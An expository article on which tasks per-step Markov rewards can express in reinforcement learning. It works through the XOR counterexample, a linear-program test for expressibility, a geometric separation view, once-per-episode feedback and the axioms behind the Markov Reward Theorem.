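# What per-step rewards can and cannot express in reinforcement learning, and what changes when only the final return is seen

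## Rewards, returns and what it means to express a task

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error how to act. At each step, the agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. It learns to maximize the total reward, so a designer who wants it to do a particular task must express that task as rewards. In the standard form, the reward at each step depends only on the current state, the action taken and the next state.

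Some simple tasks do not fit this form. Suppose an agent on a grid can move left, right, up or down, and its state is just its position. Its task is to always move in the same direction, whichever that is. Going left at every step is acceptable, but going left on one square and up on the next is not. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, showed that no reward of the standard kind makes the four acceptable behaviours better than all the others. Their theorem opened a line of work on which tasks such rewards can express. This work also bears on the practical case in which the agent gets only a single number at the end of the episode.

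### The basic terms

An environment consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a start state, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. These probabilities don't depend on earlier states or actions, which is called the Markov property. The reward is not part of the environment.

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. A memoryless policy depends only on the current state, while a history-based policy may use everything that has happened so far. A deterministic policy picks one action in each situation, and a stochastic one draws the action at random with set probabilities. An agent that follows a policy through an episode produces a trajectory, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. A history is the part of a trajectory up to some point.

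A per-step reward, or Markov reward, is a function R(s, a) that gives a number for taking action a in state s. Abel and colleagues also let the reward depend on the next state. This makes no difference to expected totals, because averaging the reward over next states gives a function R(s, a) with the same expected total.

The return of a trajectory is the sum of its rewards,

G = R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …

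where the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ below 1 the sum stays finite even if the trajectory never ends. If every episode stops after H steps (the horizon), γ can equal 1 and the return is a plain total. The value of a policy is its expected return from the start state, averaged over whatever chance may bring. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher value.

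Later proofs rely heavily on a policy's occupancy measure, which gives the expected discounted number of visits to each state-action pair. Its value d(s, a) is the sum over all steps t of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in s and takes a at step t.

### Value as a dot product

A visit to the pair (s, a) at step t adds γᵗR(s, a) to the return. If one collects these terms pair by pair and takes the average, the value of a policy π becomes

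V(π) = Σ d(s, a) R(s, a), summed over all pairs.

This is the dot product of two lists of numbers, the visits and the rewards. Only the visits depend on the policy and the environment. *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback* (Efroni, Merlis and Mannor, 2020) uses the identity for undiscounted episodes of fixed length, and *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) uses it for infinite discounted trajectories.

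In a small example, there are two states, A and B, and two actions, "stay" and "move". "Stay" leaves the agent where it is, and "move" takes it to the other state. The agent starts in A, and γ is 1/2. The top row of the table shows the rewards, and the rows below show the discounted visits of the four deterministic memoryless policies.

| | A, stay | A, move | B, stay | B, move | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
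| Reward | 1 | 0 | 3 | 2 | |
| Move in A, stay in B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Stay in A, stay in B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Stay in A, move in B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Move in A, move in B | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

An agent that moves in A and stays in B moves once, at step 0, for 1 discounted visit to A. It then stays in B forever, for 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1 discounted visit to B. Its value is 1 × 0 + 1 × 3 = 3, which matches the sum of its discounted rewards in order, 0 + 3/2 + 3/4 + … = 3. An agent that always moves is in A at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, for 4/3 discounted visits, and in B at the odd steps, for 2/3.

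Random transitions change how often a policy visits each state-action pair, but not the reward for each pair. Suppose "move" works only half the time. The policy of moving in A and staying in B then makes 4/3 discounted visits to (A, move) and 2/3 to (B, stay), so its value drops to 2, the same as staying put.

Two policies with the same occupancy measure have the same value under every reward. The two policies that stay in A are an example, since what an agent would do in B doesn't affect its return if it never reaches B. The formula also shows that a designer of per-step rewards can give each visit any weight, but cannot make that weight depend on whether another visit took place.

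### The reward hypothesis

Rewards of this kind suit many tasks. To get a robot out of a maze quickly, a designer can give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. In chess, the reward can be 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. In 2004 the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, the general claim that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives.

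*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) explains why the hypothesis matters for AI. John McCarthy, one of the field's founders, defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. If he was right and the reward hypothesis is true, then solving reinforcement learning is enough to build AI.

Whether a reward can express a task has more immediate consequences for anyone who has to tell an agent what to do. If a reward can express the task and the agent misbehaves, it makes sense to look for a better reward. If no reward can, that search will fail, and Skalse and Abate conclude that the designer needs a different method. Researchers seldom check which case they are in. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) compare the reward hypothesis to the Church–Turing thesis in computing, as a commitment that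 people make before the research starts. They urge designers to learn what conditions they place on a goal when they write it as a reward.

Sutton's wording doesn't specify what the reward may depend on. If the reward at each step may depend on the entire history, the hypothesis becomes much easier to satisfy. Abel and colleagues restrict themselves to per-step rewards for three reasons. Economics, biology and psychology also treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs. The number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that a learner may be unable to handle a reward defined on them. Finally, the field uses per-step rewards.

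### Four meanings of "express"

Whether a reward expresses a task depends on what counts as a task. Abel and colleagues imagine a designer, Alice, who first decides what she wants and then looks for a reward that will convey it to a learning agent, Bob. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares the reward to the form of a sentence and a preference over behaviour to its meaning. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, and different rewards can express the same preference. In the two-state example, doubling every reward and adding 1 changes the policies' values from 3, 2, 2 and 4/3 to 8, 6, 6 and 14/3 but leaves their ranking unchanged.

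What Alice wants can take several forms, and each sets its own test for the reward:

- She names one policy, and that policy must be optimal.
- She names a set of acceptable policies. All of them must be optimal and every other policy must be worse. Abel and colleagues call this a SOAP, for "set of acceptable policies". "Always move in the same direction" is a task of this type, with four policies in the set.
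- She ranks policies, and their values must come out in that order. The ranking may be partial, so she can leave pairs she does not care about unranked.
- She ranks trajectories of some fixed length, and their returns must come out in that order. A ranking like this can hold instructions such as "reach the goal safely within thirty steps, or failing that the halfway point within twenty".

A set of acceptable policies is a ranking with only two levels, so a reward language that can express every ranking of policies can express every such set. Abel and colleagues also consider a looser test, under which acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one. Abel and Ho use the looser test. They also restate the 2021 theorem as if every finite environment had a set that no per-step reward can express. Abel and colleagues claimed only that some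 environments do. The stronger version is false, because an environment with one state and two actions has only two deterministic policies, and a reward can make either one better or give both the same value.

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) extends the ranking of single trajectories to probability distributions over trajectories. This matters wherever the environment is random, because a ranking of single trajectories does not determine how to compare distributions over them. Only history-based policies can produce some of these distributions, so a ranking of memoryless policies would omit them.

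All these tests concern whether a reward expresses the task. Whether an agent can find the best policy, and how much experience that takes, are separate questions, which Abel and colleagues set aside. For example, a reward of 1 at the exit of a maze and 0 elsewhere, with discounting, expresses the task of getting out quickly, but it gives no guidance until the learner first reaches the exit.

### A single policy is always expressible

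If the task is a single deterministic memoryless policy, a suitable reward always exists. It gives +1 when the agent takes the action the policy prescribes and −1 otherwise. An agent that always follows the policy gets a value of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, and each departure lowers the return by 2, discounted to the start. Skalse and Abate use the same construction with 0 and −1.

In the two-state example, suppose the desired policy is to move in A and stay in B. Under the new reward, this policy has value 2, always moving has value 4/3 − 2/3 = 2/3, and staying in A has value −2.

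Per-step rewards can therefore express each of the four behaviours in the grid task on its own. For example, a reward of +1 for moving left and −1 for any other move expresses "always go left". The difficulty comes from "whichever it is", because if left and up are both best moves on every square, a policy that switches between them is also best.

The result does not always hold when we compare policies by their value from the start state, because a reward then cannot make a policy strictly better than another that differs from it only in a state the agent never reaches. Abel and colleagues use this to construct a one-policy task that no reward expresses under their strict test. If the policy must instead be the best from every state, reachable or not, the +1/−1 reward does express the task. Stochastic policies are a more serious exception. As Skalse and Abate note, no per-step reward makes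 "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if the mixture is optimal then so is playing rock every time.

The construction also has little practical use. Alice has to know the right action in every state before she can write the reward, so she has little need for Bob to learn it. Bowling and colleagues similarly object that defining goals through behaviour in general leaves the agent little to compute beyond carrying out the policy.

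### Why the rest of the ranking matters

Skalse and Abate regard the one-policy test as close to trivial and treat a task as a ranking of all policies. They argue that training in complex environments, such as robotics, often produces a policy that is far from optimal, so the reward must also rank suboptimal policies correctly.

In the two-state example, both rewards make it optimal to move in A and stay in B, but they rank two of the suboptimal policies in opposite order. Staying in A (value 2) beats always moving (4/3) under the rewards in the table, while always moving (2/3) beats staying in A (−2) under the +1/−1 reward. If training ends with a choice between those two policies, the better one depends on which reward is used.

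Abel and colleagues illustrate this with a well-known teaching example, a four-by-three grid with a wall, a goal and a fire. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" specifies the best behaviour but does not distinguish an agent that walks straight into the fire from one that never leaves the start, a difference most designers would care about.

Still, ranking every policy demands a lot. That small grid has nine squares where the agent must choose among four moves, which makes 4⁹ = 262,144 deterministic memoryless policies. Nobody would write out such a ranking by hand, but it serves as a standard for judging a reward. The standard is stricter than necessary when training reliably reaches the optimum.

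### One number per episode

Under return-only feedback, the agent sees only one number, at the end of each episode. Efroni and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, where scoring every state and action would be impractical but scoring a whole drive is feasible. The number may be the sum of per-step rewards that exist but stay hidden, as Efroni and colleagues assume. In that case the agent faces the same tasks as before but observes less. Or the number may itself define the goal, with no per-step rewards behind it. *On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies this setting, in which someone might simply judge a complete trajectory "good" or "bad". A designer can then specify tasks that no per-step reward expresses, such as "always move in the same direction".

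## Tasks that no per-step reward can express, and how to test for them

The grid task "always move in the same direction" is hard to check by hand because even a small grid has many policies. Abel and colleagues prove their theorem using a task with only two states and two actions. They also give an algorithm that takes a task and a finite environment and either finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

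### What the reward has to achieve

Abel and colleagues describe Alice, who designs the reward, and Bob, who learns from it. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and actions, that Alice knows it completely but cannot change its discount, and that she cares only about deterministic memoryless policies. They compare policies by their value from the start state. This also covers random starts, because one can add a start state from which every action leads to the desired distribution over states.

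A reward passes the equal test for a set of acceptable policies if they all tie for the highest value. It passes the looser range test if each of them has a higher value than every unacceptable policy. The two tests can give different results for the same task. *On Tasks and Rewards* (2022), a set of lecture slides about this research, gives the example "Reach the goal in less than 10 steps in expectation." Suppose the reward is −1 for every step until the goal, with no discounting. The value of a policy is then minus its expected number of steps, so every acceptable policy beats every unacceptable one, and the reward passes the range test. It fails the equal test if one acceptable policy takes three steps and another takes nine. Most designers would accept that reward, but Abel and colleagues still treat the equal test as standard because it makes a set of acceptable policies a special case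 of a policy ordering.

The slides also state the reward hypothesis as the claim that, for any task and any environment, some reward function realizes the task in that environment. A single counterexample refutes this version.

### The XOR task

The environment has two states, X and Y, and two actions, 1 and 2. The agent starts in X, and either action always moves it to the other state. Each of the four deterministic policies is named by its action in X followed by its action in Y, so policy 12 takes action 1 in X and action 2 in Y. Alice wants the agent to use each action in exactly one state, so she accepts policies 12 and 21 and rejects 11 and 22. Abel and colleagues compare this to XOR ("exclusive or"), which is true when exactly one of two statements is true.

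An agent that follows policy ij collects R(X, i) at steps 0, 2, 4 and so on, and R(Y, j) at the steps in between. Its value is

V(ij) = [R(X, i) + γR(Y, j)] / (1 − γ²).

If we add up the values of the two acceptable policies, every state-action pair appears once:

V(12) + V(21) = [R(X, 1) + R(X, 2) + γR(Y, 1) + γR(Y, 2)] / (1 − γ²).

The values of 11 and 22 add up to the same thing, so V(12) + V(21) = V(11) + V(22) under every per-step reward.

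This identity means that no per-step reward can make 12 and 21 the only optimal policies. If both have the highest possible value V\*, then the values of 11 and 22 add up to 2V\*. Neither can exceed V\*, so both equal it, and the unacceptable policies are optimal too. The task also fails the range test. If 12 and 21 each had a higher value than both 11 and 22, their values would have a larger sum, but the identity requires the two sums to be equal.

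The XOR task thus shows that some sets of acceptable policies, and therefore some policy orderings, cannot be expressed by a per-step reward. The same is true of some trajectory orderings. Over two steps, the return is R(X, i) + γR(Y, j), so the returns of the two mixed trajectories have the same sum as those of the two uniform ones, and no reward can rank both mixed trajectories above both uniform ones. Abel and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.1 that each of the three kinds of task has instances that no per-step reward can express.

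With a small change, the task passes the range test but not the equal test. Suppose Alice also accepts policy 11, so that she rejects only 22, the policy that always takes action 2. By the identity, if 11, 12 and 21 have equal values, 22 has that value too, so the task fails the equal test. It passes the range test with a reward of 1 for action 1 and 0 for action 2. At γ = 0.9, the values of 11, 12, 21 and 22 are 10, 5.26, 4.74 and 0.

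Per-step rewards can express a smaller share of rankings than of sets. In this environment, a policy's value is the sum of one part that depends on its action in X and another that depends on its action in Y. The worst policy must therefore be the one that takes the opposite action from the best policy in both states, so only 8 of the 24 strict rankings of the four policies can be expressed.

Abel and colleagues describe inexpressible tasks as those involving policies whose values must be correlated. They write that if two policies behave almost identically, a reward is unlikely to be able to put them at opposite ends of a ranking. But a reward can separate a single policy from all the policies that differ from it by one action, so similarity alone does not make a task inexpressible. No reward can express the XOR task because Alice's demands on 12 and 21 fix the combined value of 11 and 22.

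Abel and colleagues give a more realistic example of a robot that must go all the way around an obstacle in the middle of a grid, either clockwise or counterclockwise. If both directions are optimal, both moves are optimal on every square of the route. A robot whose policy is to go clockwise on one square and counterclockwise on the next would move back and forth between the two forever, yet get the same value as a robot that completes the circuit. In these cases, Alice wants a combination of actions, which a score for the whole trajectory can reward directly.

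### Other transitions and other discounts

Abel and colleagues prove that no per-step reward can express the XOR task, even if Alice may also choose the transitions or the discount (their Proposition 4.2). The discount case is simpler, because the identity holds for every γ.

New transitions do change the identity. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), which asks when maximising a proxy reward can lower the true one, examines an environment that also has two states and two actions. There the action determines the next state. If we say that action 1 leads to X and action 2 to Y, policy 12 always stays put and policy 21 always switches. The agent starts in either state with equal probability, and γ is 1/2. Working out the expected visits gives

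V(11) + V(22) = 3/2 × V(12) + 1/2 × V(21).

The weights are now uneven but still add up to 2, so the same argument applies. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, so are 11 and 22. The paper finds that the uneven weights do allow a few more rankings, with rewards able to produce 12 of the 24 strict orderings, compared with 8 in the loop.

The general argument has two cases. In the first, one of the actions in X never takes the agent to Y. If it is action 1, then 11 and 12 produce the same behaviour, although Alice accepts one and rejects the other. If it is action 2, the same is true of 21 and 22. In the second case, both actions in X can lead to Y, so every policy may visit both states. If 12 and 21 are both optimal, then both actions are best in X and both are best in Y. An action's value depends on how well the agent can do afterwards, which is the same whichever of the equally good actions it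 takes later. Any combination of best actions is therefore optimal, including 11 and 22.

### Policies that differ only where the agent never goes

Abel and colleagues' example of a one-policy task that no reward can express has the same form as the first case above. The agent never reaches the second of two states, and Alice accepts only policy 21. Policy 22 differs from policy 21 only in that second state, so the two have the same value under every reward.

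Here it is reasonable to blame the task, because Alice is asking for a difference that could never show up in anything the agent does. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this case from the XOR task. They assume that a preference between policies comes from a preference between the outcomes those policies produce, and the unreachable-state task breaks this assumption before the question of rewards arises. The XOR task satisfies the assumption but violates one of their axioms about preferences over histories. Abel and colleagues note that XOR remains inexpressible even if Alice compares policies from every state rather than only from the start.

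No per-step reward can express "always move in the same direction", for both reasons. From a fixed start square, a robot that always goes left never visits the squares above it, so its policy for those squares cannot affect its value. Starting the robot on a random square removes this problem, but a reward that makes all four directions optimal also makes every policy that mixes them optimal.

### A menu for each state

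If every acceptable policy visits every state, a set of policies is expressible under the equal test exactly when Alice can list the allowed actions for each state so that the acceptable policies are exactly those that choose only from the lists.

A reward of 0 for actions on the menu and −1 for all others expresses any such task. Conversely, suppose some reward makes exactly the acceptable policies optimal. Those policies visit every state, so they take only best actions. Any combination of these actions across states is then also optimal, so the acceptable set must contain every combination.

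In the XOR task, the acceptable policies between them use both actions in both states, so the menus would have to allow everything, which would make 11 and 22 acceptable too. The clockwise-or-counterclockwise task fails in the same way. An instruction like "never go up next to the fire" is a menu because you can check it one state at a time.

### Finding the reward with a linear program

Inspection is harder when the environment is larger, the task is a ranking, or some policies skip states. Abel and colleagues use a linear program, a standard computation that maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to equalities and inequalities between weighted sums of those unknowns. It applies here because a policy's value is the dot product of its occupancy measure and the reward, so once Alice has worked out the occupancy measures, every condition on values is a condition on weighted sums of the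 unknown rewards.

For a set of acceptable policies under the equal test, the procedure is:

1. Compute the occupancy measure of each acceptable policy.
2. List the "fringe", meaning every unacceptable policy that differs from some acceptable one in exactly one state, and compute the occupancy measures of these policies too.
3. Require all acceptable policies to have the same value.
4. Require every fringe policy to have a value at least ε lower, where ε is one more unknown.
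5. Find the rewards that make ε as large as possible. If ε is above 0, return the rewards. Otherwise, report that no reward expresses the task.

The margin ε is needed because a linear program can't include strict inequalities. Without it, a reward of 0 everywhere would meet all the conditions, since every policy would tie. Multiplying all the rewards by ten also multiplies ε by ten, so a working version needs a cap on the rewards, for example between −1 and 1.

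In the XOR loop with γ = 1/2, the occupancy measures are:

| Policy | X, 1 | X, 2 | Y, 1 | Y, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (acceptable) | 4/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| 21 (acceptable) | 0 | 4/3 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 11 (fringe) | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 0 |
| 22 (fringe) | 0 | 4/3 | 0 | 2/3 |

The program requires V(12) = V(21), V(11) + ε ≤ V(12) and V(22) + ε ≤ V(12). Adding the two inequalities gives V(11) + V(22) + 2ε ≤ 2V(12). Because V(12) = V(21), 2V(12) equals V(12) + V(21), which by the identity equals V(11) + V(22). Hence 2ε ≤ 0, so the largest feasible ε is 0 and the program reports that no reward exists.

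By contrast, a per-step reward can express the task "take action 1 in X and anything in Y". The acceptable policies are 11 and 12, and the fringe consists of 21 and 22. Since 11 and 12 must have equal values, R(Y, 1) = R(Y, 2). Both fringe conditions then reduce to ε ≤ 4/3 × [R(X, 1) − R(X, 2)]. With rewards limited to between −1 and 1, the program sets R(X, 1) = 1 and R(X, 2) = −1, which gives ε = 8/3.

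### Why it is enough to check the fringe

The program skips most unacceptable policies, which is safe because of the policy improvement theorem. If a policy is suboptimal from some state, then changing its action in a single state can produce a policy that is at least as good from every state and better from at least one. Changing one action at a time can therefore turn any policy into an optimal one without ever lowering the value from the start state.

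Suppose the program has found rewards under which every acceptable policy has a higher value than every fringe policy. Improving an acceptable policy step by step never lowers its value, so the process can't leave the acceptable set, because that would require moving to a fringe policy with a lower value. It therefore ends at an optimal policy inside the set.

Any unacceptable policy can be changed into that optimal policy one state at a time, without losing value at any step. If the changes first lead to a different optimal policy, further single-state changes reach the desired one at no loss. The last policy before this path first enters the acceptable set is on the fringe. The starting policy is no better than this fringe policy, which is worse than every acceptable policy. Every unacceptable policy is therefore worse than every acceptable one, including the unacceptable policies that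 the program did not include.

The same argument gives a quick visual check for both the equal and the range test. If a task is expressible, any acceptable policy can be turned into any other by changing one action at a time, with every policy along the way also acceptable. The XOR task fails because its acceptable policies, 12 and 21, differ in both states, and the only policies between them, 11 and 22, are unacceptable. A task can pass this check and still fail the equal test, as the set of 11, 12 and 21 does.

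An acceptable policy has |S| × (|A| − 1) neighbours, where |S| is the number of states and |A| is the number of actions. On a grid with nine decision squares and four moves, that makes 27 neighbours, so a task with two acceptable policies needs at most 54 fringe policies instead of all 262,142 unacceptable ones. Abel and colleagues give a bound of |A| fringe policies for each acceptable one, which leaves out the number of states, but the corrected bound still grows slowly enough for their result to hold.

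For the range test, the program drops the requirement of equal values and compares every fringe policy with every acceptable one. For rankings, it uses no fringe and includes one condition for each comparison in Alice's list. When Alice ranks trajectories, the program computes the discounted visits directly from each one.

### The same test as geometry

Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, states what is essentially the range test in geometric form. Each policy becomes a point, with its expected visits to the state-action pairs as coordinates. A reward together with a threshold value cuts this space along a flat surface, and the task is to get all the acceptable policies on one side and all the unacceptable ones on the other. Such a cut exists exactly when the convex hulls of the two groups have no point in common. (The convex hull of a set of points contains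 the points and every weighted average of them.)

In the XOR table, the rows for 12 and 21 average to 2/3, 2/3, 1/3, 1/3, and so do the rows for 11 and 22. The hulls meet at that point, so no cut separates them. An agent that tosses a coin at the start to choose between 12 and 21 makes the same expected visits as one that tosses a coin to choose between 11 and 22, so nothing that depends only on expected visits can distinguish the two agents.

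Miura also shows that using several rewards, with a minimum value required under each, can get around this. Bob then has to meet every minimum instead of maximising a single number. Suppose one reward is 1 for action 2 and 0 for action 1, and a second reward is the negative of the first. At γ = 0.9, the values of 11, 12, 21 and 22 under the first reward are 0, 4.74, 5.26 and 10. Requiring a value of at least 2 under the first reward and at least −8 under the second accepts only 12 and 21, the policies that take action 2 fairly often but not too often. This method can pick out any set of deterministic policies, provided that no acceptable policy has the same occupancy measure as an unacceptable one, and it never needs more rewards than there are unacceptable policies.

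A negative answer from the linear program is still useful to a designer who wants to keep a single reward. In the 2022 paper *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward (Extended Abstract)*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues suggest that it may mean the state leaves out something the task depends on. In the task of circling the obstacle, for example, the robot's position doesn't include the direction it has been moving.

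### What "efficient" means here

Abel and colleagues prove that their algorithms run in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. But the input includes the task, written out as a list of policies or comparisons. There are |A|^|S| deterministic policies, so the list for a full policy ordering grows exponentially with the number of states. Abel and colleagues estimate that the time to solve the linear program for an ordering grows as about the cube of the number of constraints. A full ranking for the nine-square grid covers 262,144 policies, and the cube of that number is about 1.8 × 10¹⁶.

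A short instruction can also describe a long list of acceptable policies. On the same grid, 4⁸ = 65,536 policies satisfy "Go up from the start square and do anything elsewhere". The algorithm is fast when Alice has a few policies in mind, but it doesn't help her turn an instruction into a list of policies.

The result also depends on letting rewards take any numerical value. Abel and colleagues prove that if rewards must come from a fixed finite set, such as 0 and 1, deciding whether some reward function satisfies a list of policy comparisons is NP-hard, so no polynomial-time method exists unless P = NP. Their proof translates a logic problem into a reward design problem. Each variable gets two end states, one for "true" and one for "false", and comparisons between policies force exactly one of the two to have reward 1. A clause such as "x or y or z" becomes an action that leads to the three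 corresponding end states with equal probability. Requiring this action to be better than one that always earns 0 forces at least one of the three rewards to be 1. A reward function that satisfies all the comparisons therefore gives a solution to the logic problem. The proof uses rewards that depend only on the next state.

### One reward for several environments

Alice may not know which environment Bob will face. If there are finitely many candidates with the same states and actions, she can put the conditions for all of them into one linear program, which will find a common reward if there is one.

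There may be no single reward that expresses a task in several environments, even when the task is expressible in each one separately. Abel and colleagues give an example in which the agent goes from the start to one of two states, P or Q, with equal probability. Alice wants it to take action 1 in P and action 2 in Q. In the first environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so an agent that does this ends up in P and stays there. A reward of 1 in P and −1 in Q expresses the task. In the second environment, the effects of the actions are reversed, so the agent ends up in Q and the reward must be reversed too.

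Abel and colleagues conclude that Alice must know exactly which environment Bob will inhabit, but their example covers only rewards that depend on the state alone. If the reward may also depend on the action, as it does everywhere else in this discussion, Alice can make one reward work in both environments by assigning 1 to the desired action in P and in Q, −1 to the undesired one, and 0 at the start. Abel and colleagues acknowledge the restriction and suspect that similar conflicts arise for richer rewards, but they don't prove it.

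The example does illustrate a practical trade-off. If Alice rewards Bob for being in P, he can work out how to get there himself, but the reward fails if the actions have different effects than she expected. Rewarding particular actions still works in that case, but Alice has to know the right actions beforehand.

### How often random tasks fail

Abel and colleagues ran their algorithm on random tasks in small random environments to see whether inexpressible tasks are rare. By default, an environment had four states, three actions, a discount of 0.95 and randomly chosen transitions, and a task had two acceptable policies. For each data point, they drew 200 tasks and estimated the fraction that some per-step reward can express, under both the equal and the range test. They varied one feature at a time: the number of states, the number of actions, the discount, the randomness of the transitions,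 the number of acceptable policies, and how much these policies differ.

The fraction was below 1 in nearly all cases. More tasks passed the range test than the equal test, as the theory predicts. The fraction fell as the number of acceptable policies grew. It also fell as those policies became more spread out, which Abel and colleagues found the most striking trend. To control the spread, they took one random policy as a reference and built the others from it by flipping a weighted coin in each state. On heads, they gave the new policy a random action in that state.

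We can derive the effect of spread for tasks with exactly two acceptable policies. By the one-action-at-a-time check, such a task is expressible only if the two policies differ in just one state. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies, which form 3,240 pairs, and 324 of those pairs differ in just one state. If every pair is equally likely, at most one task in ten is expressible under either test. Policies that are further apart are more likely to differ in two or more states, which makes the task inexpressible.

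Abel and colleagues conclude that inexpressible tasks are not confined to a few contrived environments, and the experiment is good evidence for that. But it doesn't measure what share of the tasks people care about are inexpressible. A random pair of policies means "do exactly this or exactly that, and never a mixture", and few instructions have that form, though "go round clockwise or counterclockwise" does. Many ordinary instructions allow or forbid actions state by state, and a uniform draw over sets of policies will seldom produce one. Abel and colleagues also warn that the trends are probably specific to the environments they chose.

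### Learning from a reward built this way

In a second experiment, Abel and colleagues tested whether an agent can learn from a reward designed by their algorithm. They used the four-by-three teaching grid with the goal and the fire. With probability 0.35, the agent slips and moves at right angles to its chosen direction, with either side equally likely. The task had two acceptable policies, both extremely cautious. Under both, when the agent is next to the fire, it chooses a move at right angles to the way forward and relies on a slip to make progress.

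The learner used Q-learning, a common method that estimates the value of each action in each state from experience. Abel and colleagues ran it 50 times with the designed reward and 50 times with the usual reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire. Each run had 250 episodes of ten steps. After each episode, they took the policy that was best by the learner's current estimates and measured how closely it matched the nearer of the two acceptable policies, counting only the states it would visit.

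The learner quickly learned an acceptable policy with the designed reward. With the usual reward, it settled slightly short of a perfect match, because that reward makes somewhat different behaviour optimal. Abel and colleagues point out that neither policy is necessarily better, since the two rewards express different goals.

The result confirms that the designed reward works in a noisy environment with an ordinary learning method. It is weak evidence about learning speed, because the algorithm took the two target policies as input and the experiment scored both learners by their distance from those targets.

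## Which preferences over histories a per-step reward can represent

The linear program tests one task in one environment at a time. Bowling and colleagues looked for a rule that holds in any environment. They start from preferences over histories instead of policies, and they give five conditions, or axioms. A preference has a matching per-step reward if and only if it meets all five, provided the discount may vary from step to step. The first four come from the decision theory that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s, and the fifth is new.

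Here, a transition t is an observation and the action the agent takes next. If the agent sees the full state, a transition is a state-action pair. A history is a finite sequence of transitions. Alice, the designer, compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over histories. Her preferences don't depend on the environment, which only limits the lotteries a policy can produce. She prefers one policy to another if, from some step onwards, she always prefers the lottery the first has produced so far to the lottery the second has produced.

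### The four classical axioms

Suppose a robot can deliver a parcel on time, deliver it late or lose it.

- Completeness: Alice can compare any two lotteries, even if she is indifferent between them. For example, she can compare a certain late delivery with a coin toss between "on time" and "lost".
- Transitivity: if she likes "on time" at least as much as "late", and "late" at least as much as "lost", then she likes "on time" at least as much as "lost".
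- Independence: mixing the same third outcome into both options, in the same proportion, does not change her preference. If she prefers "on time" to "late", she also prefers "heads on time, tails lost" to "heads late, tails lost".
- Continuity: if one outcome ranks between two others, some gamble on the outer two is exactly as good as the middle one. She might find a late delivery exactly as good as a 90% chance of "on time" and a 10% chance of "lost".

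Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a preference satisfies these axioms exactly when there is a utility function u that assigns each history a number so that Alice prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. Her break-even gambles determine these numbers. If "on time" has utility 1 and "lost" has utility 0, then "late" has utility 0.9. The 1 and the 0 are arbitrary, because multiplying all utilities by a positive number or adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the preference. Bowling and colleagues choose the constant so that the empty history has utility 0.

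### A reward that depends on the whole history

The four axioms are already enough to produce a reward of some kind. For a transition t that comes after history h, define

r(t; h) = u(h then t) − u(h).

The reward for each transition is the change in utility it brings. When we add up these rewards along a history, the intermediate utilities cancel, which leaves the utility of the whole history. Maximising the expected sum of rewards is therefore the same as maximising expected utility.

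This works even for the XOR task, in which Alice wants the agent to use action 1 in one of two states and action 2 in the other. Suppose a history lasts two steps and has utility 1 if the agent takes different actions in the two states, and 0 otherwise. The first step earns no reward. Taking action 2 in the second state earns 1 if the agent took action 1 in the first, and 0 if it took action 2.

Bowling and colleagues call this version of the reward hypothesis trivial, and computing its reward requires the entire history. They therefore ask what other conditions a preference must satisfy for the reward to depend only on the latest transition.

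### The fifth axiom

Alice's preferences only rank lotteries, but they also carry information about how strongly she prefers one to another. Suppose she prefers A to B by exactly as much as she prefers C to D. In terms of utility,

u(A) − u(B) = u(C) − u(D), which gives ½u(A) + ½u(D) = ½u(B) + ½u(C).

Each side of the second equation is the expected utility of a coin toss, so the statement about strength means that Alice is indifferent between two coin tosses. Uneven odds can express other ratios.

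Now suppose that a per-step reward does represent her preference, so that the utility of t followed by h is r(t) + γ(t)u(h). Putting t in front of two lotteries A and B adds r(t) to both and multiplies the gap between them by γ(t):

u(t then A) − u(t then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)].

Rewriting this equation as an indifference between lotteries gives the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference. For every transition t there must be a number γ(t) between 0 and 1 such that, for all A and B, Alice is indifferent between these two lotteries:

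- "t then A" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise B
- "t then B" with probability 1/(1 + γ(t)), and otherwise A.

The axiom is easiest to picture when γ(t) = 1. Suppose Alice flips a fair coin to choose between going to a concert and going to the dentist, and one of the two outings begins with a bus ride. Whichever outing includes the bus ride, she has an even chance of each outing and an even chance of taking the bus. Under the axiom, she doesn't care which outing the bus ride delays, however much she prefers the concert.

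With this axiom added to the first four, Bowling and colleagues prove their Markov Reward Theorem. A preference satisfies all five axioms if and only if it has a utility function with u(empty history) = 0 and

u(t then h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h).

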